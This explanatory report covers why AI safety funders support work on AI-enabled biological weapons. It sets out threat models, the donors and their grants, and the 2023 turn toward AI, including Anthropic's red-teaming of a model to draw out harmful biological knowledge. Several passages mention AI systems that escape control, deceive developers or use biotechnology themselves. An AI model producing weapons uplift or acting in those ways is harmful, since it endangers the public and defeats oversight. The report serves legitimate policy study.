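# Why AI safety donors fund work on AI-enabled biological weapons

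## What is AI-enabled biological risk, and who are the donors?

AI-enabled biological risk is the danger that AI will make a severe outbreak of disease more likely or more deadly. Governments and biologists worried about germ weapons and laboratory leaks long before chatbots. In the past few years, AI companies, researchers and officials have begun to ask whether AI systems could help someone cause such an outbreak. The worst cases are called global catastrophic biological risks, meaning biological events severe enough to threaten civilisation or human survival. AI has not caused such an event. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field, know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen and a laboratory confirmed that it worked.

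A handful of philanthropic funders support work on this problem, several of them because they fear human extinction. Some also fund research on AI takeover, meaning harm by AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend and escape human control. Biological weapons mostly belong to a different category called misuse, which is harm by people who use an AI system for their own ends.

### The chain from intent to release

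A threat model describes who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and how large the harm is. A deliberate biological attack has five steps: someone must want to do it, know enough, get the materials, produce the agent and release it.

Two kinds of AI are relevant to the chain. General-purpose language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, can find, combine and explain written knowledge. Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data to predict or design things such as proteins and genomes.

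| Link | What a chatbot could affect | What a biological design tool could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Little | Nothing |
| Knowledge | Most of its effect: gathering published science, explaining it, answering follow-up questions | Predictions and new designs, for people able to interpret them |
| Materials | Planning and logistics | The difficulty of checking DNA orders, since new designs may not resemble known ones |
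| Production | Advice when laboratory work goes wrong | Little directly: a design still needs someone to make it |
| Release | Planning | The properties of the agent, but not its delivery |

Design tools take more expertise to use. In *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an early 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer, a reporter with a doctorate in neuroscience describes looking up a half-remembered protein in the database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. She could make little of what she found. A chatbot could define the terms for her, but she judged that doing anything with the results would still take far more expertise.

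The two kinds of tool also differ in who controls them. Most people reach chatbots through companies that can refuse a request or close an account. Many design tools are free to download, and nobody can recall a downloaded copy. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail. Of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source. The distinction between chatbots and design tools may not last. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Transformer that he expects people to send biological questions to AI agents, which will run the specialist tools and explain the output in ordinary language.

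An attack needs every link, so its chance of success is roughly the product of the chances of getting past each one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in ten would-be attackers gets past each of the four links after intent. Then one in ten thousand succeeds. If AI gave all of them the knowledge they lacked, one in a thousand would succeed, which is ten times as many but still a small share. The same arithmetic explains why a donor worried about AI might fund work that doesn't involve AI. A check that stops nine in ten illicit purchases of materials would cut successful attacks tenfold, wherever the attackers got their knowledge. DNA synthesis screening, in which sellers of made-to-order DNA check what a customer has ordered and who the customer is, applies at the materials link. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that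 most of what should be done about biological risk has nothing to do with AI.

The calculation wrongly treats the links as independent. A person with laboratory training meets both the knowledge and production requirements, and may also have access to materials. Release is a separate difficulty even for a capable group. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon it had made itself and killed 14 people. Manheim thinks the cult had never worked out how to release the agent, and that the toll could otherwise have been far higher.

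### Who might cause harm, and how

AI's contribution to the chain is called uplift, meaning how much better a person does a task with an AI system than with other resources such as the internet. Chan and colleagues use the word more loosely, for AI's power to speed up research and reduce the expertise it requires. Under the narrower definition, a model that recites a textbook perfectly gives no uplift to someone who already owns the book and can follow it. Early sceptics of the subject made the same point about search engines. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risk, answered in Transformer that asking a question and getting a synthesised reply is very different from searching for the pieces and probably failing to find them.

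How much uplift someone gets depends on where they start.

- A novice has no laboratory training. AI can supply information and advice, but the novice still has to do the physical work. Experiments so far have found larger gains for novices on computer-based tasks than at the bench.
- A trained individual, from a biology graduate to a working virologist, can ask precise questions and spot bad answers, and for that reason may gain more than a novice. An insider at a laboratory already has access to its equipment and materials, so safeguards built into an AI model do less to stop him.
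- A state or large group already employs specialists, so its relative uplift is probably small. Chan and colleagues warn that a modest improvement could still matter more in absolute terms there, because the group has the people and facilities to use it.

People who work on the problem disagree about which of these to fear most. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written that renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious but otherwise average people, and that there may be many of them. On this view, the world has been safe because few people have had both the wish to kill on a vast scale and the skill to do it, and AI could supply the skill. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices.

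Some historical evidence supports the view that biological attacks are rare because few people want to carry them out. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, yet the deadliest attack with a biological weapon in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. But Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history, too few to show whether lack of knowledge is what holds people back. Chatbots are a serious concern if it is, but they change much less if the main obstacle is a lack of hands-on skill or motive.

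Donors also worry about harms other than attacks. In a 2026 call for proposals, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving listed three concerns: bad actors who use AI to pursue new biological weapons, AI systems that themselves use biotechnology in harmful ways, and well-intentioned scientists who create something catastrophic. Its example of the third is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules found in nature. Some scientists fear that immune systems would fail to detect them. Specialists treat accidents in legitimate research as a matter of "biosafety" and use "biosecurity" mainly for deliberate or unauthorised acts, but funders' biosecurity programmes often cover both.

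An AI system using biological weapons itself is an AI takeover scenario. The intent would be the system's, and the knowledge might be too. Materials, production and release would still be physical steps, so the system would presumably need automated laboratories or people acting for it, knowingly or not. DNA sellers who screen orders could therefore hinder both terrorists and rogue AI systems. One grant can address both threats, so it is hard to infer a donor's motive from a list of grants.

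### The donors

Coefficient Giving, based in San Francisco, was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It recommends almost all the grants of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former journalist. Most of that money goes through their foundation, Good Ventures, and donor-advised funds. According to Forbes India, the couple have given away more than $4 billion, with the largest share going to global health. Other billionaires, including Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, have begun to contribute, but their money has helped start funds to reduce lead poisoning and promote economic growth, so the biosecurity grants presumably still come mainly from Moskovitz's fortune. The couple gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic in 2021, and the couple moved that stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early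 2025.

Coefficient Giving has separate funds and teams for AI and biology. Its Global Catastrophic Risks division covers both, and George Rosenfeld is the division's deputy director, according to *A Personal Letter from George Rosenfeld on Transformative AI* (Rosenfeld, 2026). The biology team writes on its fund page, *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*, that it began its work five years before COVID-19 and focuses particularly on technological risks. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads the team, was previously director of research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to his Coefficient Giving staff profile, *Andrew Snyder-Beattie*.

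The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. It has little endowment, and its *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work* describes it as a "virtual fund" that helps donors decide where to give. Tallinn sets out his priorities, and a panel of recommenders evaluates the applications. Smaller sums go out faster through individuals whom Tallinn or the fund's advisers trust. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported receiving $200,000 to give to charities largely as he saw fit. For 2026 the fund expected to distribute $20–40 million. It added themed rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement but none on biosecurity, so a biosecurity group would have to compete in the general round.

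Sentinel Bio gives only to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. In 2024 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit that also works on biological threats, described it as a new philanthropic fund about to launch. The Hertz Foundation's *Claire Qureshi, MBA*, a profile of Sentinel Bio's chief executive, says the fund's near-term emphasis is on preventing risks where emerging technology meets biology. It is less clear whose money Sentinel Bio directs. The only clue is Longterm Wiki's *Sentinel Bio Grant*, an online summary of a grant notice, which says Sentinel Bio "advised an external donor" to give $1,076,000 to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. This suggests that at least some of the money belongs to others.

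Longview Philanthropy, which began in Britain, advises wealthy people who want to reduce catastrophic risks, including those from AI, nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics. It also runs pooled funds that smaller donors can contribute to. The money comes from its clients and contributors.

The OpenAI Foundation, the newest of the large funders, is the nonprofit that controls the maker of ChatGPT. Its wealth is a 26% stake in the company, worth around $130 billion in March 2026 according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The foundation has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", its term for preparing society for problems caused by AI. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, by its chair Bret Taylor, lists biosecurity as one of the resilience programme's three initial areas, alongside AI's impact on young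 people and the safety of AI models. The biosecurity work is meant to cover natural outbreaks as well as AI-enabled ones. The foundation's head of life sciences came from Coefficient Giving.

These funders do not all share the same philosophy. Longtermist donors give great weight to the long-run future, and so to risks of extinction or collapse. This description fits the Survival and Flourishing Fund well, and it also fits the part of Coefficient Giving that works on catastrophic risks. It fits the OpenAI Foundation poorly, because much of the foundation's programme concerns present-day illnesses and jobs.

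### How donors choose

Coefficient Giving explains in *Cause Selection* that it chooses causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, and it can include the odds of a global catastrophe. Neglectedness is how little attention the problem gets from others, especially major philanthropists. Tractability is whether a funder has clear ways to contribute to significant progress. The organisation looks for causes that are strong on some combination of these criteria, and does not require a cause to rank first on all of them.

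Supporters of the method sometimes write it as a product:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The factors stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order, and the intermediate units cancel. Neglectedness falls as spending grows. If one risk is twice as large as another but already receives ten times the money, and the two are equally tractable, an extra dollar does five times as much good on the smaller risk. A donor can therefore favour work on biological misuse without believing it to be the largest danger from AI.

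Legibility is how easily officials can understand a risk and act on it using existing categories, laws and agencies. For biological risk, governments already have public health agencies, lists of dangerous pathogens and a treaty that bans biological weapons. A risk's legibility doesn't depend on its size, and even an enormous risk can be hard to fit into any ministry's remit. Legibility overlaps with tractability, because money spent on persuading a government achieves more when officials understand the subject. But work that needs no official's consent, such as research on a better pathogen detector, can be tractable even if officials don't understand the risk.

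Donors who worry about AI may emphasize biological weapons among its possible misuses for several reasons. They may think the risk is the largest. They may think their money does the most good there, even if another risk is larger. They may already have had staff and grantees in biosecurity when AI became a concern, and have funded the people they knew. Or they may emphasize biological weapons because officials understand them more readily than AI that deceives its developers. These explanations can all be true at once. The evidence for them is, respectively, in published risk estimates, the results of past grants, the dates and recipients of those grants, and what donors and their grantees tell governments. Grant records are also needed to show how strong the emphasis is, since a funder can talk about one risk a great deal and spend more on another.

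## What biosecurity work did these donors fund before 2023?

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, began funding biosecurity in 2015, seven years before the release of ChatGPT. Other foundations had funded such work earlier, but most had stopped.

### The foundations that came first

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, an American funder of science and economics, ran the largest of the earlier programmes. By its own count, it spent $44.1 million on biosecurity between 2000 and 2010. The programme began before the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters made bioterrorism a national worry. Foundation staff studied the field, decided which people and organisations mattered most, and invited a few of them to submit proposals. In one project, building engineers worked on better air filtration for large buildings.

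Sloan's exit seems to have followed from its usual funding period and had little to do with the state of the problem. Paula Olsiewski, who directed the programme, told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2013) that Sloan typically funds a subject for ten years, apart from a few long-running programmes. Biosecurity had taken about 6% of Sloan's giving. Many of the groups Sloan had supported continued without its funding. The Center for Biosecurity of UPMC, a think tank, published a history of the programme, Gronvall's *Preparing for Bioterrorism* (2012). The think tank had become the UPMC Center for Health Security by 2013. It later moved to Johns Hopkins University and became Open Philanthropy's main biosecurity grantee.

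The Carnegie Corporation, a New York foundation, started with arms control. In 2000 its board approved a group of grants to strengthen the treaty that bans biological weapons. The treaty talks made no progress, and the foundation turned instead to communication between scientists and policymakers and to "dual-use" research, meaning legitimate science that someone could also use to do harm (Carnegie Corporation, 2009). Other funders gave smaller sums. The Ford Foundation's *University of Maryland Foundation* grant record shows $155,000 in 2009 for designing a system to oversee work on dangerous pathogens.

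Little of this private money remained by 2013. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity*, a brief first look at the cause from January 2014, identified one foundation with a dedicated programme, the Skoll Global Threats Fund, which spent about $1.5 million on it in 2011. Sloan, Carnegie and the MacArthur Foundation had all left the field. The US government spent about $5.6 billion on civilian biosecurity in 2012, though less than a tenth went to programmes devoted solely to biosecurity.

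### Why Open Philanthropy chose the cause

Open Philanthropy began as a project inside GiveWell. Its first look at biosecurity relied mainly on conversations with four people in the field, including Olsiewski and Tom Inglesby, the head of the think tank that Open Philanthropy would later fund heavily. The four were well placed to know where the gaps were, and some of them also stood to gain from a new funder. Open Philanthropy's researchers guessed that natural pandemics posed the largest current threat and that engineered ones could overtake them as biotechnology spread. They admitted they had no strong sense of what a philanthropist should fund.

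*Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (Berger, 2014) compared biosecurity with other catastrophic risks. Alexander Berger, then on GiveWell's staff, argued that these risks as a group do well on importance and neglectedness but poorly on tractability, since nobody has much experience of preventing such events or can easily tell whether they have succeeded. He also argued for worrying more about man-made dangers than natural ones. If humanity had faced a 10% chance of extinction every 10,000 years, it would have had only about a 4% chance (0.9^30) of surviving the roughly 300,000 years it has existed. Natural extinction risk is therefore probably low, but new technologies have no comparable record. Berger noted that the argument is weakened because only a species that has survived can look back on its history.

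Berger ranked biosecurity first, research on deliberately cooling the climate second and AI third. Biosecurity appealed to him because a single programme could address both credible present threats and more speculative future ones. He also thought that private money might influence much larger government spending. His main concern about AI was powerful autonomous systems. He considered accidents and AI-enabled crime worth addressing but did not count them as catastrophic risks, so AI-assisted terrorism was not part of his case for funding work on AI. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, added a note saying that he found AI considerably more promising than Berger did.

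By March 2015 biosecurity was the organisation's top priority among catastrophic risks. GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update* (2015) called it the most threatening risk on the list, "with the possible exception of artificial intelligence". The field was also large and complicated enough to occupy a full-time specialist, whereas AI safety had few researchers to fund and Elon Musk had just committed $10 million to it. Biosecurity work could also show results sooner, because measures against ordinary outbreaks would help against engineered ones. But GiveWell saw a danger that a programme might pursue the short-term benefits and lose sight of its long-term purpose.

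Open Philanthropy's *Global catastrophic risks* (2016) listed two focus areas, biosecurity and advanced AI. It justified them separately, and the case for biosecurity did not depend on AI. Biosecurity had come first from the start partly because it offered enough work for a specialist, which made it easier to act on than AI, even though AI's backers thought it might be just as dangerous.

### The grants

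One of the earliest grants went to the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, a group of former officials and lawmakers that later became the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. Open Philanthropy made the grant while it was still investigating biosecurity as a cause, before the panel published its October 2015 report, which made 33 recommendations on American biodefence. When Open Philanthropy funded the panel again, it hoped for new laws or executive action and for champions in Congress. It thought the government's aims in biodefence overlapped substantially, though not perfectly, with its own, and that progress looked feasible.

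Open Philanthropy hired Jaime Yassif as its specialist, and the big grants followed. The table gives the main ones with known amounts.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | $16 million over three years | General support and a programme on catastrophic biological risks |
| Before October 2019 | Nuclear Threat Initiative | $6 million over three years | Its biosecurity programme |
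| September 2019 | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | $19.5 million over three years, later raised to about $20.2 million | Policy research, advocacy and a fellowship |
| After September 2019 | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | $1.86 million | Master's and doctoral students |
| December 2021 | Individuals | About $540,000 | Work and study in biosecurity |
| Late 2022 | SecureBio | $1.42 million over three years | Research on risks from advanced biotechnology |

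These six grants total about $46 million, slightly more than Sloan spent in its decade of biosecurity funding. Four-fifths of the money went to one centre, but the list is incomplete, so the centre's share of all the biosecurity grants would be lower.

Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) explains the first large grant. Yassif considered the centre one of the best biosecurity organisations. It had influenced policy in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when the US government was more interested in biological threats. Open Philanthropy thought it had accomplished less since, partly because officials had lost interest and partly because the centre depended on government grants and contracts. Senior staff spent their time raising money and managing projects they thought less important, and they may have been less candid with the agencies that funded them. About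 $1.5 million a year would free them from such projects, and up to $1.3 million more would pay for new hires, including a communications director. The centre would devote about a third of its money and staff time to catastrophic risks and the rest to general health security. The next grant, described in Good Ventures' *CHS* (2019), funded the same mixture of work and added the centre's Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity fellowship, which trains people early in their careers.

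The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) had similar aims but put more emphasis on international rules. It planned to use its grant to start projects on catastrophic biological risks, promote international norms, improve outbreak monitoring and press governments for measurable commitments. The Gates Foundation added $250,000 for an index of countries' readiness for epidemics, which NTI developed with Johns Hopkins and the Economist Intelligence Unit.

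Open Philanthropy's largest grant to a policy centre in these years was $55 million to Georgetown University in 2019 to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which advises officials on technology and security. The grant was mainly for work on AI, but the centre later employed biologists such as Steph Batalis.

Open Philanthropy also funded scientific research. Claire Zabel, a programme officer there who spent about half her time on biosecurity, judged in *Research and development to decrease biosecurity risks from viral pathogens* (2018) that natural pathogens, "and to a greater extent engineered" ones, could cause global catastrophes. Her colleagues identified few hard scientific barriers to making vaccines much faster, and they thought antiviral drugs had received too little attention. Open Philanthropy funded the biochemist David Baker's attempt at a universal flu vaccine,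 which it regarded as a long shot.

The work of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was closer to what donors would later want from AI companies. He had spent years warning that advances in his field could make pandemics easier to cause. He co-founded SecureBio to work on defences, including DNA synthesis screening and early detection of outbreaks. Open Philanthropy gave SecureBio $1,420,937 for research on reducing risks from advanced biotechnology. The grant notice is undated, but a third-party list dates the grant to November 2022.

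The donors made small grants to bring newcomers into biosecurity. In a 2017 talk, *Biosecurity as an EA Cause Area*, Zabel told effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and careers, that they had known of the cause for some time but had not looked into it as deeply as AI. In 2018 Open Philanthropy paid for graduate study and internships for six people who shared its interest in catastrophic biological risks. By December 2021 it was spending about $540,000 on a round of such awards, according to its *Biosecurity Funding for Individuals*. Good Ventures also describes funding for four doctoral students and four master's students at Johns Hopkins.

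### The case for engineered pathogens

Donors could have spent all of this on natural outbreaks, which had killed far more people than biological attacks. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) gives the fullest account of why longtermists looked elsewhere. Evolution tends to keep natural diseases from being both very deadly and very contagious, but deliberate design might escape that limit. Extinction from disease is still unlikely, according to the paper, because an outbreak would have to reach remote populations and overcome rare natural resistance as well as medicine.

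Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the risk in three ways:

- They took the answers to an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford. The median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 2% from an engineered pandemic and 0.05% from a natural one.
- They started from a published estimate of how often risky pathogen research might cause a pandemic, and assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction. That gave an annual risk between 1.6 in 100 million and 8 in 10 million.
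- They extended the historical pattern of deaths from terrorism and war, in which larger events are rarer at a steady rate, up to attacks that kill more than 5 billion people. Assuming that a tenth of those would end in extinction, they got about 1.4 in a million per year for terrorism and 0.5 in a million for war.

Spread over the years to 2100, the survey figure is roughly 2 in 10,000 a year, more than a hundred times the highest calculated figure. The conference participants surveyed were not a random sample, and nobody had tested how good they were at such forecasts. The calculations are also weak in places. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the 1 in 10,000 figure "somewhat arbitrary", and the third method extrapolates from mostly small attacks to one that would kill most of humanity. They respond that the calculations use past data and so leave out the main future danger, that the cost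 and skill needed to make advanced weapons may fall. They also argue that even a tiny risk justifies spending if extinction would prevent all future lives. That argument is much weaker for readers who give future people little weight, but it keeps some force because, under the third method, rare catastrophes would also account for most of the deaths among people alive today.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Snyder-Beattie also worked, published the best-known estimates in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from natural ones. He defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, such as an unrecoverable collapse. His figure for engineered pandemics is a judgement he made after weighing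 the evidence. It is over 200 times the highest figure that Millett and Snyder-Beattie's calculations would give for a century, but close to what the 2008 conference participants had guessed.

Ord put the risk from AI that does not share human values at 1 in 10 and the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. He warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, so the two ranges overlap. Engineered pandemics came second on his list, so the longtermist case for funding biosecurity depended partly on how neglected it was.

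When asked in 2018 how neglected biosecurity was, Zabel said in *Open Philanthropy Project update on biosecurity* that far more people and money went into it than into AI safety. She thought the neglected part was work on the very worst cases. Measures that would help only in an extreme emergency had few backers, because governments face little pressure to prepare for events that have never happened.

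### Keeping hazardous details private

Funders and grantees also became cautious about "information hazards", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for risks that come from spreading true information. For example, a specialist who describes a weakness to get it fixed may also reveal it to an attacker. This caution affected what outsiders could know about their work.

Leaving each expert to decide what to publish doesn't solve the problem, because of what Bostrom and his colleagues call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose 20 well-meaning people each know the same dangerous fact, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe to release. The chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and nobody can withdraw it once it is online. In her own work, Zabel wanted to share a document with someone she considered trustworthy, but she held it back because an adviser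 she respected disagreed, even though the caution felt excessive to her.

She acknowledged that secrecy has drawbacks. It makes recruitment harder, leaves people unsure what to work on, and makes donors harder to check. A funder that believes it knows of a serious weakness can't fully explain why it is paying to fix it, and a critic who asks for the evidence may get only a general description. The published reasoning for these grants is therefore probably less detailed than the private reasoning, and outsiders can't tell how much stronger the private reasoning was.

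### Worries about one large funder

The 2017 Johns Hopkins grant was worth about $5.3 million a year, as much as the centre's previous budget. Open Philanthropy expected the budget to rise to about $8 million, with the grant covering roughly two-thirds of it. The grant was meant to free the centre from dependence on the government, but it made the centre dependent on a single private funder instead.

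When Open Philanthropy awarded $16 million to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in 2017, it listed among the risks to the grant's success that the centre gave catastrophic risks a lower priority than it did. It wasn't much concerned, because it planned to work with the centre on choosing projects and the centre was open to its "ongoing input". That arrangement could worry anyone who wanted the centre to set its own agenda, though most of the money was unrestricted. Two-thirds of the centre's effort would stay on general health security, which Open Philanthropy considered necessary for the worst cases too. The centre's *Open Philanthropy Project Awards $16 Million to Center for Health Security* (2017) presents general health security and catastrophic risks side by side.

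Zabel reported resistance from some biosecurity specialists, who feared that speculative dangers would draw money and attention away from people suffering now, a worry she called very reasonable. She said others had become more receptive, and pointed to the many articles submitted to a special issue on catastrophic biological risks in *Health Security*, the Johns Hopkins centre's journal. But the centre was Open Philanthropy's biggest grantee in the field, so it is unclear from the submissions whether researchers had been persuaded or were drawn by the funding. She herself worried that young people would take a grant as a strong endorsement of a career path that Open Philanthropy did not yet understand well.

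A second large funder, the FTX Future Fund, opened in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and some of his colleagues. It named biological risk among its main interests, alongside AI, and had committed about $130 million across all its causes by the end of June. Its biosecurity recipients included SecureBio and HelixNano, a vaccine company. Bankman-Fried's brother Gabe also ran a lobbying group, Guarding Against Pandemics, that pressed Congress for more spending. When FTX collapsed in November, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. Some grantees who had already received money feared that the bankruptcy estate would demand it back. Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply to it instead, which made the field even more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

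### People and organisations in place by the end of 2022

Open Philanthropy had a biosecurity team with several years' experience. It lists Snyder-Beattie, who had moved there from Oxford, as the investigator for the 2019 Johns Hopkins grant. Two years earlier, he had helped make the academic case for spending on extreme biological risks.

Yassif moved from a funder to an organisation it funded. Wiblin, interviewing her for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, introduced her as a former Open Philanthropy programme officer who had become a senior fellow. *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Yassif, Korol and Kane, 2023) lists her as vice president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which Open Philanthropy funded. The field was small, and its funders, advisers and grantees often knew one another.

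Several of these organisations later worked on AI. SecureBio began testing language models for biological knowledge. The Nuclear Threat Initiative set up the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, which works on DNA synthesis screening. Georgetown's centre had analysts who could explain both AI and biology to officials. Donors also had grantees at the Johns Hopkins centre and the Bipartisan Commission who already knew lawmakers and civil servants working on biodefence.

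## How did AI enter biosecurity funding in 2023?

Open Philanthropy began 2023 with separate programmes for AI and biosecurity. By the end of the year, several organisations it had funded were working on the overlap between AI and biology, and President Joe Biden had signed an executive order that treated biological weapons as one of the main dangers of advanced AI. AI companies and researchers took most of the early public steps. OpenAI, for instance, ran safety tests on GPT-4 before releasing it in March, and its published results touched on chemistry and biology.

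### Helena's meeting and Sandbrink's paper

Helena, an organisation that sets up projects on global problems, started a six-month review of biological risks in January. According to Helena's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI*, its staff consulted nearly 100 people from universities, government, public health and business. Many pointed to weak oversight of the tools for designing and making genetic material. Helena then brought senior people from government, industry and think tanks to the Rockefeller Foundation's centre in Bellagio, Italy, for two and a half days. They mostly discussed AI, but also research that makes dangerous pathogens more dangerous.

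Mark Dybul, a physician and Helena member, wrote the statement that came out of the meeting. He called for government task forces on AI, compulsory DNA synthesis screening and possible controls on access to powerful models. He also wanted stricter oversight of pathogen research and better detection of outbreaks. Biosecurity groups were already working on screening and detection, and AI gave them a new argument for both. Helena says it pays for its nonprofit projects through bodies that include its own foundation, and it names no outside donor, so by its own account it chose the subject itself.

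The field's current distinction between chatbots and design tools comes from *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023), which Jonas Sandbrink, then a doctoral researcher at Oxford, released in June and later revised. He coined the term "biological design tools" in the paper. He argued that language models could spread existing abilities to more people, while design tools could make the worst possible attack worse, at first mainly when used by skilled people. If chatbots also made design tools easy to use, both could happen together.

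Sandbrink took his examples from failed weapons programmes. Aum Shinrikyo's lead scientist had a doctorate in virology but may have misunderstood a basic fact about one of the agents he was trying to make. ChatGPT readily explained the point when Sandbrink tested it. He also considered whether a chatbot could supply "tacit knowledge", the know-how that people seldom write down. He thought it probably couldn't teach muscle memory, such as how to handle a pipette, but might supply the small adjustments to a procedure that experienced scientists could put into words, or knowledge normally spread across a team of specialists. The difficulty of running large teams in secret had limited the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, and Sandbrink thought that AI agents able to do research might eventually let a small group do the same work without a large team.

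He expected design tools to matter to governments as well. The United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans because they didn't keep well and might have harmed friendly troops. If AI made such weapons more predictable, states might find them more attractive.

Sandbrink called these risks largely speculative. He asked for careful studies comparing AI with the internet, independent tests of models before release, and mandatory screening of DNA orders. Open Philanthropy was paying for his doctorate, though he wrote that the paper represented only his own opinion. The funding does not show who thought of the topic.

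### Anthropic's tests and Amodei's testimony

Meanwhile, Anthropic's staff and outside biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours over six months "red teaming" the company's model, or deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses. They tried to get harmful biological information out of a version without the monitoring used on Anthropic's public product.

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) reported that the model sometimes produced detailed, accurate knowledge at an expert's level. This was rare in most areas, but larger models did better. Anthropic concluded that AI without safeguards could speed up a malicious person's work compared with the internet alone. It thought the effect was probably small but growing quickly, and that the danger could become real within two or three years. It also found that changes in training and automatic filters reduced harmful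 answers. Anthropic kept the detailed findings private because it considered them highly sensitive. It still wanted to run a comparison with a search engine, so its conclusion that AI could speed up such work presumably rested on the experts' judgement.

Dario Amodei presented these conclusions to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July, the day before the company published them. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) sorted AI's dangers by when he expected them to arrive. He described bias, privacy problems and misinformation as already present or close, and large-scale misuse, particularly of biology, as two to three years away. The last was the danger that powerful autonomous systems might threaten humanity as a whole.

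Amodei told the senators that making a biological weapon takes some knowledge that nobody can find on Google or in textbooks. He said AI systems could already supply part of it, though "incompletely and unreliably". He saw a substantial risk that the systems of 2025 or 2026 would supply all of it unless developers added safeguards. He presented this as an extrapolation from past progress.

He concentrated on the middle group because, although he believed the long-term risks were at least potentially real, he thought their "abstract and distant" nature made them hard to write policy for. He said it might be best to approach them indirectly, by first dealing with nearer risks that would "serve as practice". Besides protecting chips and models from theft, he wanted compulsory tests of new models and more money for the science of testing, with the National Institute of Standards and Technology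 in charge. Testers would put biology, cyberattacks and radiological materials first because those threats were both severe and close. The same tests could later measure whether an AI system was able to escape human control.

Anthropic made a similar connection in its own post, saying it expected the methods to help with more distant risks, such as AI systems that deceive people. One reason it gave for the work was that governments are "naturally familiar with" national security. In a later post, Anthropic attributed its early focus on biological weapons to the scale of the possible harm, and said it understood why people might be sceptical of that priority. Amodei's testimony alarmed senators of both parties, according to TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023).

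Anthropic led this step. Donors had no documented role in the tests, but they had ties to the company. Moskovitz's 2021 investment was a major part of its first funding round, which raised $124 million. Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. These ties gave critics grounds to ask whose interests the warnings served, but they are not evidence that a donor suggested the warnings.

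### RAND, NTI and the executive order

Amodei pointed to testimony on the same subject that Jason Matheny, president of RAND, had given to the Senate on 8 March that year. RAND is an American think tank that has advised officials for decades. Open Philanthropy knew Matheny well. It had funded Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where he was the founding director before he worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. In 2023 he belonged to the trust that chooses part of Anthropic's board.

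Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023 for work on risks from advanced AI. It also helped fund RAND's Meselson Center, a small new unit working on biological threats. Sella Nevo, the centre's director, told VentureBeat that its work so far had covered disease surveillance, DNA synthesis screening, risky research and the overlap between AI and biology.

On the advice of its AI governance team, Open Philanthropy gave RAND another $6 million some time after July 2024 to spend at Matheny's discretion. He put it into RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. Under terms like these, the donor chooses a person it knows a good deal about, and that person chooses the projects.

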